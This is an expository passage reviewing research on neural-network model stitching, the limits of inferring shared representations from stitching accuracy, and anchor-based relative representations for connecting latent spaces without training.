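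Kotama and colleagues also chose a pair of models that was favourable for stitching. The two models have the same number of layers and the same width, and their base versions were trained on the same text collection, The Pile. They also share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, so the vectors at each position correspond to the same piece of text and can be paired directly. With different tokenizers, collecting paired data to train a stitch would take an extra step because the tokens would not line up.

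## Does a successful stitch show that two networks represent the same information?

Researchers often take a low stitching penalty as evidence that the sender and the receiver have learned the same thing. They reason that the receiver's upper layers were fitted to one kind of input, yet work almost as well on the sender's vectors after a map too simple to do much computing. They conclude that the sender's vectors must already contain the same information as the receiver's, in different coordinates. Bansal and colleagues argued that networks with very different internal representations would fail to stitch. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) started from a similar intuition, that representations serving similar purposes must in some sense encode similar information.

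The weak step is the one from "works as well" to "contains the same". Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, work out what strictly follows from a perfect stitch. Let $Z_1$ be the sender's representation, $Z_2$ the receiver's, and $Y$ the correct answer. If the receiver's upper layers make the best possible use of $Z_2$, and the stitch may be any function, a stitch with no penalty exists exactly when

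$$I(Z_2;\,Y \mid Z_1) = 0.$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, the information $Z_2$ adds about the answer once we know $Z_1$. So a perfect stitch means the sender's representation contains all the information *about the answer* that the receiver's contains. In a ten-class problem, the answer carries at most $\log_2 10 \approx 3.3$ bits, and a layer of 512 numbers can hold far more. The rest of what the two layers encode could differ completely without affecting the penalty.

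To show that two representations contain the same information about the input, we would have to replace $Y$ with the input itself, which is a much harder test because it amounts to reconstructing the whole image. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations that pass this test can be stitched on every task computed from the input, but success on one task doesn't imply that they pass it. A successful stitch on a finer task is stronger evidence of shared information. Almudévar and Ortega checked this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, and found that pairs of layers nearly always scored at least as high on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes.

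The condition also explains why the stitching penalty depends on direction. A layer's input can always be stitched into its output, because the layer itself can serve as the stitch, but the reverse usually fails if the layer discards information. Almudévar and Ortega compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers and found that stitching often worked much better in one direction than the other. They therefore require a good stitch in both directions before calling two representations functionally similar.

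### Late layers into early ones

Bansal and colleagues had joined layers at matching depths, but Hernandez and colleagues joined every depth to every other. They trained 16 small ResNets, with 10 to 18 layers, on CIFAR-10, and each scored above 90% by itself. They then stitched all 256 ordered pairs, resizing the image grid when its size differed between the two sides of the stitch.

A sender layer worked well at every receiver layer that came earlier, measured as a fraction of each network's depth. The researchers had expected it to fit only one receiver layer, or perhaps a few neighbours. The stitched network still reached about 90% accuracy when a representation from near the end of the sender was fed in near the start of the receiver. Stitching early sender layers to late receiver layers did not work. The same pattern appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. With an untrained network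 on either side, accuracy was low except at some joints near the ends, so the stitch wasn't solving the task alone.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that stitching matches similar representations. An early receiver layer normally gets fine detail such as edges and textures, and on the standard account a late sender layer has discarded much of that detail. Perhaps late layers keep more detail than that account assumes, or perhaps the receiver can produce the right answer from class information alone. Hernandez and colleagues also propose a "hacking" hypothesis, in which the stitch produces vectors that are unlike the receiver's normal inputs but still lead to the right answer.

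Their own test of this hypothesis was inconclusive. They measured how far a task-trained stitch's output was from the receiver's own vectors, using the distance for a directly matched stitch as the reference for a small distance. The task-trained stitches were usually further away, but by less than they had expected from the hypothesis. The directly matched stitches had poor accuracy even after 30 passes through the training data, whereas the task-trained stitches had needed four.

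### Is a layer most similar to itself?

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence for something like hacking. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, stitched layers at all depths, and recorded which layer was most similar to a given one. This should be the layer itself within one network, and the layer at the same depth between two networks of the same design. The table gives the share of cases in which each method picked the right layer. Guessing would give 12.5% for the ResNets, which have 8 blocks, and 8.3% for the transformers, which have 12.

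| Method | Same ResNet | Same transformer | Two ResNets | Two transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching, scored by accuracy | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.50% | 25.19% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

Under task-loss matching, a transformer layer ranked as most similar to itself only about a quarter of the time. This probably understates how well the method works, because when many pairs of layers reach almost the same accuracy, tiny differences decide which one ranks first. Direct matching scored 100%, but a layer can always match itself perfectly through a stitch that changes nothing. Comparisons between different networks are more informative. In these, direct matching does much better on ResNets, but when scored by accuracy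 it is barely better than guessing on transformers.

For each layer, Balogh and Jelasity trained a detector to separate the activations produced by ordinary CIFAR-10 images from those produced by unrelated images. When the stitch had been trained on the task loss, the detector could in most cases completely separate the stitched vectors from the receiver's own activations. This happened even for some layers stitched to themselves, where training started with a stitch that changed nothing and moved it away from that perfect match.

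Directly matched stitches, by contrast, gave high accuracy only when the detector classed their vectors as ordinary. Balogh and Jelasity therefore recommend direct matching for measuring similarity. They also tested how well similarity scores track differences in how accurately a simple classifier can read the two layers, and direct matching ranked at or near the top in most of these tests. All their models were image classifiers.

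### Colour patches, noise and birdsong

Hernandez et al. and Balogh and Jelasity stitched networks that had all learned the same task from the same images, so those networks may have represented the same information even if the scores were unreliable. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built cases in which the networks are known to represent different information.

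One experiment used a version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which each digit had its own background colour (red for zeros, green for ones, and so on), so the images could be classified by either colour or shape. A ResNet-18 "digit" network was trained on images with random background colours, so it had to rely on shape. Another ResNet-18, the "colour-only" network, was trained on coloured patches with no digit. On the images where colour and shape agree, the intact digit network scored 97.8%. The stitched network, with the colour-only network as the sender and the join before the first residual block, scored 99.9%. By the usual standard, a network that had never seen a digit was therefore fully compatible with one that had learned to ignore colour.

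The usual standard also led to a contradiction, because each network appeared to supply a better representation than the other's own. The colour-only network scored 68.6% on these images by itself, since the digits were new to it, and 98.5% with the digit network as its sender.

In this experiment, information about shape could have passed through the colour network's layers even though that network didn't need it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues stitched a colour-only sender into a receiver trained on ordinary greyscale digits, and trained and tested the stitch only on plain colour patches, which look nothing like digits. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every joint, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on its own digits.

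They then replaced the sender's activations with noise. They drew ten random vectors, one per class, and scattered 6,000 points around each. These clusters also stitched successfully into the digit network.

The same approach worked on larger models. The table shows accuracy for ResNet-50 networks, with the receiver's reference score in the last column. The "Stylized" network was trained on a version of ImageNet in which the textures of paintings replace the real ones, so only shape is useful.

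| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Classifier | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise → ImageNet | 4.77 | 4.11 | 96.59 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.13 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) → birdsong | 15.40 | 19.00 | 25.00 | 46.20 | 75.60 | 88.40 | 77.98 |
| ImageNet → Stylized | 58.39 | 58.61 | 61.53 | 65.31 | 70.43 | 74.34 | 60.18 |
| Stylized → ImageNet | 10.61 | 11.23 | 17.60 | 30.26 | 45.45 | 49.17 | 76.13 |

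The birdsong network had learned to recognise ten bird species from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound. With the stitch placed just before its classifier, it sorted photographs from ten ImageNet classes with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 77.98% on its own recordings. Stitching the Stylized network into the ImageNet network failed at every stitching point by this standard.

The important result is that the stitched accuracies are high at all. They are hard to compare with the reference scores because, in most rows, the receiver's reference score comes from a different and often harder test. Ten flat colours are easier to tell apart than ten handwritten digits, so a stitched accuracy of 100% against a reference of 99.0% doesn't show that colour patches are a better input than digits. Smith and colleagues chose these references because they were stricter than the alternative, which is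 the receiver's score on the sender's images without a stitch (6.59% for the birdsong network).

### Why clusters are enough

Smith and colleagues suspect that these stitches work because the sender's vectors fall into well-separated clusters, one per class, whatever the clusters are based on. Simple algebra shows why such clusters would be enough for a stitch to work.

Suppose the sender puts all inputs of class $k$ close to a mean $m_k$, for $K$ classes. For each class, pick a target $t_k$ in the receiver's latent space, for example a vector that the receiver confidently assigns to the class we want. We need an affine stitch $s(v) = Mv + c$ that sends every mean to its target. Subtracting the equation for class 1 from the others leaves

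$$M(m_k - m_1) = t_k - t_1, \qquad k = 2,\dots,K.$$

A matrix $M$ that satisfies all of these exists for *any* choice of targets if the $K-1$ differences $m_k - m_1$ are linearly independent. Setting $c = t_1 - Mm_1$ then completes the stitch. Means that meet this condition are called *affinely independent*, so no three lie on a line, no four lie in a plane, and so on. Random means meet it almost surely if the layer has at least $K-1$ dimensions. The layer before ResNet-50's classifier has 2,048 dimensions, more than the 999 required for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

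Take three classes in the plane. A colour network puts red patches at (0, 0), green at (1, 0) and blue at (0, 1). A digit network puts zeros at (4, 0), ones at (0, 4) and twos at (−4, −4). To send red to "0", green to "1" and blue to "2", use

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}-4&-8\\4&-4\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}4\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The stitch maps red to $c$, which is (4, 0), green to the first column plus $c$, which is (0, 4), and blue to the second column plus $c$, which is (−4, −4). A slightly bluish green at (0.9, 0.1) lands at (−0.4, 3.2), close to the digit network's ones. The digit network now classifies colours perfectly, although neither network has learned anything about the other's subject.

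The pairing of red with "0" is arbitrary. With $c=(0,4)$ and columns (−4, −8) and (4, −4), red becomes "1", green "2" and blue "0". Smith and colleagues ran this experiment on real networks by stitching a digit classifier to itself and training the stitch on labels shifted by one, so that an image of a 7 counted as an 8. This worked well in the later layers and less well in the early ones. An intact classifier has to represent a 7 and an 8 differently to tell them apart, yet the stitched network treated the sender's representation of a 7 as equivalent to the receiver's representation of an 8.

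The construction fails if the means are badly placed. With blue at (2, 0) instead, the three colours lie on a line, and any affine map that sends red and green to their targets must send blue to (−4, 8), which is nearest to the ones. The construction can also fail if the clusters are too spread out. An input at $m_k + e$ lands at $t_k + Me$, so the error $e$ must be small enough to keep that point in the right region. When Smith and colleagues widened the noise clusters from a radius of 0.5 to 1.0, the accuracy of a digit receiver fell from 99.7% to 96.0%. The intact network's accuracy was 98%, so they could make the stitching penalty positive or negative by choosing the noise level.

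The algebra holds exactly only when the stitch is a full matrix, as it is just before the classifier. At earlier stitching points, a 1×1 convolution must use the same small matrix at every image position, so success isn't guaranteed. The noise failed at the stitches before the first two blocks of the ImageNet network, although Smith and colleagues think longer training might have helped.

When two networks are stitched at a late layer, the resulting accuracy mostly measures whether the first network separates the classes, which a linear probe can measure with less computation. At early layers, Bansal and colleagues found that stitching lowers accuracy only slightly even when the first network is untrained. Their networks may well have shared features, but a small drop in accuracy at an early or late layer is poor evidence that they did.

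### How far the counterexamples reach

Unlike ordinary stitches, the noise and birdsong stitches are trained on a task that isn't the receiver's. These experiments show what a receiver can be made to do through a stitch, which isn't the same as what happens in a typical comparison. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that they deliberately left the original setting to rule out leaks.

Their coloured-digit experiment stays closer to the original setting, since the stitch trains on images and labels that suit both networks, but information about shape could have passed through the stitch. So no single experiment both keeps the ordinary setting and guarantees that the sender lacks the information the receiver relies on. Together, the experiments still make a strong case against inferring from a successful stitch that two networks represent the same information. In the ordinary setting, task-loss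 matching rewards the stitch for transmitting anything that separates the classes, and the noise results show that a signal with no other content can be enough for the stitch to succeed.

*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests measuring unwanted learning in the stitch by using a randomly initialised network as the sender, much as Bansal and colleagues did. This control would have revealed the problem with the colour patches. When Smith and colleagues passed plain colours through an untrained network and stitched it into the greyscale digit network, the result was again 100% at every joint. But the control catches only cases in which an untrained network already separates the classes. On harder images, a network that relies on colour and one that relies on shape could both easily beat an untrained sender.

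Self-stitching, which Mai and colleagues used to separate the stitch's contribution from the sender's, has a similar limit, because the comparison can't show which features of the input the sender encodes. When the digit network of Smith and colleagues was stitched to itself, its accuracy on the images where colour and shape agree rose from 97.8% to 99.5%. The colour-only sender scored higher still, at 99.9%, although self-stitching accounts for most of that gain.

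### Matching more than the answer

Direct matching is a harder test because the stitched vector for each image has to resemble the receiver's own vector for that image. A digit network represents a slanted 7 and an upright 7 somewhat differently. The background colour is the same for both, so a sender that encodes only colour can at best reproduce the average 7, leaving all the variation within the class as error. Direct matching also rules out shifted labels, since the target for an image of a 7 is the receiver's own representation of that 7.

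This protection weakens towards the end of a classifier, where training tends to pull each class into a tight cluster. If little variation remains within classes, reproducing only the class averages gives a nearly perfect match. Direct matching is therefore most useful in the middle of a network. It also counts differences that the receiver's later layers ignore, a drawback familiar from the work of Csiszárik and colleagues.

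Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, propose a compromise in which the stitch must match the receiver at the joint and at every later layer up to the last one before the classifier. Write $b_l(x)$ for the intact receiver's activations at layer $l$ and $\tilde b_l(x)$ for the stitched network's activations there. With the joint at layer $j$ of a receiver with $k$ layers, training minimises the average over inputs of

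$$\sum_{l=j}^{k-1} C_l\,\frac{\|\tilde b_l(x)-b_l(x)\|}{\|b_l(x)\|},$$

where the weights $C_l$ add up to 1 and are equal by default. Keeping only the first term gives direct matching, apart from the scaling, and keeping only the last gives a version of final-feature matching. Errors that the later layers amplify now count for more. Labels and final answers play no part, so the stitch can't gain simply by pushing vectors across a decision boundary.

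One test stitched together two classifiers that each scored 0% on adversarial images, which are photographs with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes. The stitch was trained on these images. Under task-loss matching, the stitched network gained accuracy on adversarial images and lost accuracy on clean ones. The stitch had created an ability that neither original network had. Functional latent alignment and direct matching did not produce this effect.

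In another test, they added a small marker to each training image, using a different marker for each class. Neither network had seen the markers before. Task-loss stitches learned to use the markers and did worse on clean images, while the matching methods usually held up much better. However, when Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched deep layers of an ImageNet network into a CIFAR-10 network, even functional latent alignment exploited markers whose location indicated the class.

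They also re-examined why late layers can be stitched to early ones. Functional latent alignment reproduces the pattern without labels, so they conclude that the pattern is a real property of the networks and not a by-product of training the stitch on the task. Late layers apparently keep enough information to serve as input to much earlier ones. When they averaged the scores for the two stitching directions, each layer of a self-stitched network was again most similar to itself. This somewhat weakens Balogh and Jelasity's argument from their sanity check, but not their finding that task-trained stitches produce abnormal vectors.

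Athanasiadis and colleagues revised the paper in 2026 as *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, which responds directly to Smith and colleagues. The new version checks whether the two networks are insensitive to the same differences between images. For each photograph in the training set, the researchers start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's representation of the resulting image is almost identical to that of the photograph. They then train the stitch on these artificial images and test it on real ones.

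Suppose the sender encodes only colour. An artificial image can then match a red "0" in the sender's latent space yet contain no digit. A receiver that relies on shape will respond differently to this image than to a real "0", so a stitch trained on its responses will fail on real images. If both networks ignore the same differences, the artificial images work as well as the originals for training the stitch. Athanasiadis and colleagues report that training on artificial images reveals differences between networks trained on different cues, even where ordinary stitching had hidden them. It also makes networks hardened against adversarial images look less similar to ordinary networks than earlier stitching studies had suggested. The method needs the receiver's own outputs or activations as targets, because a stitch trained on plain labels would learn the right answers however the receiver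 responded to the artificial images.

### Why a failed stitch is ambiguous too

Balogh and Jelasity argue that task-loss matching can still provide evidence that two representations are *not* functionally similar. This is reasonable in principle, because failing a lenient test is stronger evidence than failing a strict one. In practice, though, a stitch can fail for several other reasons.

A stitch may fail because training did not find a good one. Mai and colleagues got a failed shallow stitch to work by changing only how they trained it. Even direct matching followed by a linear classifier reached 49.4% accuracy with that stitch, about twice that of task-loss training alone, so the information was clearly passing through. When Smith and colleagues stitched noise into a VGG19 network, accuracy varied between 40% and 80% depending on the stitch's starting weights.

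The stitch may also be too rigid. Almudévar and Ortega measured how much of one layer's variation could be reconstructed from another layer. The share always rose as they moved from rotations to rotations with scaling, and then to affine maps. So two layers that fail a stitching test can pass it when the stitch is allowed a more flexible family of maps.

A stitch can also score low because the sender is weak at the task, as the Stylized network was. Stitched into the ImageNet network, it reached at most 49.17%, well below the reference of 76.13%. But the intact Stylized network scores only 56.18% on stylized images, so most of the shortfall existed before stitching. The same stitch looks successful when compared with the 7.15% that the ImageNet network scores on those images by itself.

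A useful check is to stitch a network to itself. If this fails at a given joint, something is wrong with the stitch or its training. Smith and colleagues found an example when they heavily penalised large weights in the stitch. A colour network stitched into a digit network before the classifier scored 9.74%, no better than guessing. The colour network stitched into itself scored only 10.28%, so the first result was not good evidence that the two networks were incompatible. Failure is much better evidence of a real difference when the self-stitch succeeds, training starts from a good solution found by direct matching, and several repeats give the same result.

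### Which tests support which kind of equivalence

A low penalty for a stitch trained on the task loss supports the claim that two networks have interchangeable parts, in the direction tested and for the task and data used. That is enough for many engineering purposes. For example, Mai and colleagues combined vision models to save computation, and the combination could work even if the models didn't encode the same information.

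Accuracy alone doesn't show that two networks give the same outputs. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can err on different images and so disagree on up to 20% of all images. Testing for the same outputs requires comparing predictions image by image, which is why the 2026 revision by Athanasiadis and colleagues measures how closely the stitched network's predicted probabilities match the receiver's.

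If direct matching or functional latent alignment succeeds on new images, the sender *encodes* enough information to largely recover the receiver's activations. This doesn't show that both networks *use* the same information, since a network may encode features that don't affect its answers. Also, if every zero is on a red background, a match can't show whether the networks share information about colour or shape. Finding out requires inputs that separate the two, such as a zero on a green background, or artificial images that one network can't distinguish from real ones.

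## How do relative representations connect networks without training a stitch?

A stitching layer has to be trained again for every pair of networks. In *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) proposed rewriting each network's vectors in coordinates that don't depend on how its latent space is oriented. They choose a list of reference inputs, called *anchors*, and describe every other input by how similar its vector is to each anchor's vector. These similarities can match across two networks even when the raw vectors are very different.

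### The definition and its invariance

Let $E$ be an encoder and $a_1,\dots,a_k$ the anchors, in a fixed order. The *relative representation* of an input $x$ is the list of cosine similarities

$$r(x)=\big(\cos(E(x),E(a_1)),\;\dots,\;\cos(E(x),E(a_k))\big).$$

The relative representation has $k$ entries whatever the width of the encoder, so spaces of different widths can be compared. The anchors must be kept in the same order so that each entry refers to the same anchor in both networks.

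Suppose that one network's vectors are the other's after an orthogonal map $Q$ and a rescaling by a positive number $s$. Then for any two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(sQu,\,sQv)=\frac{s^2\,u^\top Q^\top Q\,v}{s\|Qu\|\;s\|Qv\|}$$

$$=\frac{u^\top v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}=\cos(u,v),$$

since $Q^\top Q$ is the identity and $Q$ leaves lengths unchanged. Every entry of $r(x)$ is a cosine of this kind, so the two networks give the same relative representation.

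The two word encoders from the opening section can serve as an example, with "cat" and "truck" as anchors. Encoder A puts "cat" at (1, 0) and "truck" at (0, −1). If it puts "tractor" at (3, −4), a vector of length 5, the cosines between "tractor" and the two anchors are 3/5 and 4/5, so its relative representation is (0.6, 0.8). Encoder B is A after a 90-degree rotation, which puts "cat" at (0, 1), "truck" at (1, 0) and "tractor" at (4, 3). The two raw vectors for "tractor" are at right angles, but B's cosines are again 3/5 and 4/5. Doubling all of B's vectors would not change these cosines.

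Shifting the vectors changes the relative representation. If we subtract 4 from the first coordinate of every vector in B, "cat" moves to (−4, 1), "truck" to (−3, 0) and "tractor" to (0, 3), and the relative representation of "tractor" becomes (0.24, 0). Moschella and colleagues accept this weakness because networks commonly contain normalisation steps that centre their vectors. Stretching one axis more than another also changes the cosines.

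### What "zero-shot stitching" means

The *decoder* is the part of a network that turns a representation into an answer or an image. To connect networks without training a stitch, one encodes the anchors with network A, converts A's vectors for the training data into relative ones, and trains a decoder on those. To then use network B, one encodes the same anchors with B, converts B's vector for a new input in the same way, and passes the result to the decoder. Adding B changes no weights, and each additional encoder requires only another $k$ encodings.

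The decoder must have been trained on relative vectors, though. A decoder trained on ordinary vectors takes, say, 768 activations in a particular coordinate system as input and can't use a list of cosines. So the method can't connect two ordinary trained networks without retraining the decoder.

Training on relative vectors reduces accuracy only slightly. On six of the seven image and graph datasets that Moschella and colleagues tried, the scores were within about a point of those for ordinary vectors. On CIFAR-100, which has the most classes, the score fell from 68.9 to 66.7.

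### Results across seeds, architectures and languages

The simplest test used two sets of English word embeddings, FastText and Word2Vec, trained on different text. Moschella and colleagues used 300 random words as anchors and compared about 20,000 words. They scored each word by the reciprocal of its counterpart's rank in the other space, so an average of 1 would mean the counterpart always came first. The average was 0.94 in one direction and 0.98 in the other, compared with 0.00 for the raw vectors. The match was not exact, though. The average cosine between a word's two relative vectors was 0.86, and the overlap scores suggest that a word shared only about half of its ten nearest neighbours across the two spaces.

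The table gives the stitching results. The autoencoders compress an image into a vector and reconstruct it, and each swap joined an encoder and a decoder trained with different random seeds. The architecture rows average over swaps among four pretrained text encoders (ELECTRA, RoBERTa and two versions of BERT). In the language rows, a classifier trained on English reviews was applied to reviews in another language, using an encoder for that language. Autoencoder scores are reconstruction errors, so lower is better. The rest are F1 scores, which measure classification quality out of 100.

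| Test | Ordinary vectors, own encoder | Ordinary, swapped | Relative vectors, own encoder | Relative, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, new seed | 1.58 | 100.56 | 2.78 | 8.16 |
| Variational autoencoder, new seed | 2.84 | 91.27 | 5.22 | 14.97 |
| Architecture: question types (TREC) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Architecture: encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 98.6 | 7.0 | 97.4 | 80.5 |
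| Architecture: reviews, good or bad | 87.8 | 49.6 | 85.1 | 72.4 |
| Architecture: reviews, exact stars | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |
| Language: Spanish | 91.5 | 43.7 | 90.1 | 82.8 |
| Language: French | 91.5 | 54.4 | 90.1 | 78.5 |
| Language: Japanese | 91.5 | 48.7 | 90.1 | 65.7 |

Relative vectors make swapping possible where it had failed completely, but most swaps still lose a good deal of performance. A score of 66 for Japanese is modest on a task with two possible answers. The DBpedia scores have a standard deviation of 21 points, so some swaps must have gone much worse than others.

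Results for image classifiers are similarly mixed. The test used four pretrained encoders, three vision transformers and one convolutional network (RexNet). Relative classifiers scored 73 to 82 on ImageNet with their own encoder and 31 to 62 with another. Classifiers trained on ordinary vectors could be swapped only between encoders with vectors of the same width, and then scored below 0.1. The lowest relative scores involved RexNet, the only encoder whose latent space had more dimensions than there were anchors, and Moschella and colleagues suspect the number of anchors was the reason.

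### Fitting the map from the anchors instead

The anchors can also be used to calculate how one space is rotated relative to another. *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) uses them this way, so it needs no special decoder. The method pads the narrower space with zeros, standardises every coordinate using the anchors' mean and spread, fits a map from the sender's anchor vectors to the receiver's, undoes the standardisation, and passes the result to the receiver's existing decoder. Most versions of this direct matching use a formula instead of a training loop.

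The experiments compared several families of map. The affine map was fitted by gradient descent, the linear map by least squares, and the orthogonal map by Procrustes analysis. The number of anchors was roughly the width of the space. The table shows scores averaged over all pairs of encoders, each with a linear classifier.

| Dataset | No swap | Swap, no map | Relative | Affine | Linear | Procrustes |
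|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.76 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| MNIST digits | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| TREC | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| DBpedia | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Direct translation outperforms relative representations in every comparison here, often by a wide margin. Part of that margin may come from the experimental setup, because relative representations did much better on TREC in the original study, which used a partly different set of encoders.

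Maiorca and colleagues conclude that these spaces differ mostly by an orthogonal map, since the rigid Procrustes fit does about as well as the affine one. That is plausible, but with so few anchor pairs, a more flexible map can fit the anchors and still be wrong elsewhere, and a rotation is less prone to this. The Procrustes fit may therefore do well partly because it is rigid, even if the true relation isn't quite a rotation. Maiorca and colleagues also call the losses negligible, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but not for DBpedia, where the score drops from 0.78 to 0.66.

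The same procedure used 1,000 anchors to connect the 500-dimensional latent spaces of two training runs of an image autoencoder. On MNIST, the average cosine between translated and true vectors rose from 0.09 without a map to 0.90 with the Procrustes fit and 0.94 with the affine map. Reconstruction error fell from 0.14 to 0.02 with either map. Because the affine map matched the latent vectors slightly better on all four datasets, Maiorca and colleagues infer that autoencoder spaces differ by more than a rotation.

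They also translated text embeddings into the space of image embeddings, using 2,000 news articles with their pictures as anchors. Classifiers trained on picture embeddings sorted articles into news categories better when given translated text embeddings than when given the pictures' own embeddings, probably because an article's text reveals its category more clearly than its photograph does.

### Images and captions without a fitted map

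In *ASIF*, Norelli, Fumero and colleagues (2022) used relative representations to build a rival to CLIP, the image-and-text model, from an image encoder and a text encoder that had never been trained together. Their anchors are 1.6 million captioned images from the web. ASIF represents a new image as a list of its similarities to the anchor images, and a candidate caption as a list of its similarities to the anchor captions. If similar images have similar captions, an image and its correct caption should have nearly the same list. To classify a photograph, you write a caption for each class ("a photo of a triumphal arch") and pick the one whose list is closest to the photograph's.

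Raw lists this long are mostly noise, because weak similarities to a million irrelevant pairs outweigh the few strong ones. ASIF therefore keeps only the 800 largest entries, sets the rest to zero, and raises the remaining values to the eighth power. A similarity of 0.9 then counts about 26 times as much as one of 0.6, instead of 1.5 times as much.

On ImageNet, ASIF classified 60.9% of images correctly, compared with 68.6% for a CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs and 31.3% for one trained on 15 million public pairs. However, ASIF's image encoder had already learned from ImageNet's labels. With a smaller encoder trained without labels, ASIF scored 53.0%. On CIFAR-100, ASIF scored 50.2%, compared with 68.7% for the CLIP model trained on 400 million pairs.

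The link between the two encoders is just a stored list, so changing it takes seconds. ASIF's accuracy at sorting satellite photographs into ten classes was 29.4%. After Norelli and colleagues added 100 captioned satellite images to the list, accuracy rose to 82.2%. Deleting a pair removes its influence completely, and one can trace any answer to the pairs behind it. However, the whole list has to stay in memory, and every query has to be compared with all of it.

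### Fewer anchors and other invariances

Matching inputs can be hard to collect. *Bootstrapping Parallel Anchors for Relative Representations* (Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues, 2023) starts from a few known pairs, called the *seed*, and estimates the rest. The anchors in space X are all known, but beyond the seed, their counterparts in space Y are not. As Moschella's thesis, *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), describes it, the procedure first uses the seed's embeddings in Y to approximate the full anchor set. Each step then computes relative representations in both spaces with the current anchors, pairs up the points with the Sinkhorn algorithm (a fast method for finding a soft one-to-one matching), and adjusts the estimated anchors so that paired points become more similar. This reduces the number of known pairs needed by about a factor of ten, but not to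 zero, and a bad early matching could in principle reinforce itself.

Another line of work changes the similarity function. Shifting a space, as in the example above, changes the cosines but not the distances between the words, while enlarging it changes the distances but not the cosines. In *From Bricks to Bridges* (2023), Cannistraci, Moschella and colleagues compute several relative representations with different similarity functions and combine them, so users don't need to know in advance how two spaces differ. They report good results across changes of dataset, architecture and training settings. They also found that a well-chosen subset of the functions could do as well as the full combination. The approach can't cover distortions for which nobody can write down a suitable function.

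*Latent functional maps*, which Fumero, Pegoraro and colleagues introduced in 2024, compare functions on two spaces instead of points. Maiorca (2026), in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, includes them in a doctoral thesis on alignment methods of this kind. The idea comes from the study of three-dimensional shapes. First, link each input to its nearest neighbours in each latent space, which gives two graphs. Each graph has a set of smooth patterns, like the vibration modes of a drum, and a few dozen of them approximate any function that varies slowly over the graph, such as the distance from a given anchor. Let the columns of $F_X$ and $F_Y$ hold such functions for matching anchors, and the columns of $\Phi_X$ and $\Phi_Y$ the smooth patterns. One then looks for a small matrix $C$ with

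$$C\,\Phi_X^\top F_X \;\approx\; \Phi_Y^\top F_Y.$$

With 50 patterns per space, $C$ has 2,500 entries, while an affine map at width 768 has more than half a million, so fewer anchors can determine $C$. If the two graphs have the same shape, $C$ is close to diagonal, except where patterns vibrate at the same rate and can mix. Its structure therefore measures how similar the spaces are, and the thesis also applies the maps to stitching and retrieval. The method needs the neighbour graphs to be alike, which is a weaker requirement than equal angles, but it fails when inputs that are close in one space are not close in the other.

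### The case against random anchors and plain cosine

Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products*, argue that the original design choices, random anchors and cosine similarity, are both poor. Random anchors may cluster in one region or nearly duplicate each other, so that many entries of the relative vector carry the same information. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, which can be informative, and is distorted by shifts and uneven stretching. Transformers are especially affected because their embeddings often lie in a narrow cone. Cosines are also unstable for vectors near the origin, where a tiny change can reverse the direction.

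They replace random anchors with learned averages. From a shared pool of paired inputs, they compute $A^i = PX^i$, where the rows of $X^i$ are encoder $i$'s vectors for the pool and each row of $P$ holds weights that add up to 1. Every encoder uses the same $P$, so each anchor combines the same inputs with the same weights in every space. Averaging also cancels some of the quirks of individual points. They train $P$ so that the anchors cover the space and point in different directions and, in one version, so that several encoders agree. A new encoder only has to encode the pool, with no further training.

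They replace the cosine with the *whitened inner product*,

$$s(x,a)=(x-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of all the encoder's vectors and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how far the vectors spread in each direction. Subtracting the mean removes shifts, and $\Sigma^{-1}$ evens out the spread. If a second encoder's vectors are $Mx+c$ for an invertible matrix $M$, the $c$ cancels and the covariance becomes $M\Sigma M^\top$, so

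$$(x-\mu)^\top M^\top\,(M\Sigma M^\top)^{-1}\,M(a-\mu)=(x-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

Any invertible affine map, not only a rotation, leaves the score unchanged. In practice, Svendsen and colleagues adjust $\Sigma$ slightly to keep the calculation stable, which makes the invariance approximate.

The table shows F1 scores for some of the swaps with 300 anchors. The image task has 20 classes and the review task has two. The learned anchors are the version trained to make the representations from several encoders match.

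| Sender → classifier | Sender with its own classifier, ordinary vectors | Random anchors, cosine | Learned anchors, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| RexNet → ViT-B | 81.6 | 53.1 | 78.3 |
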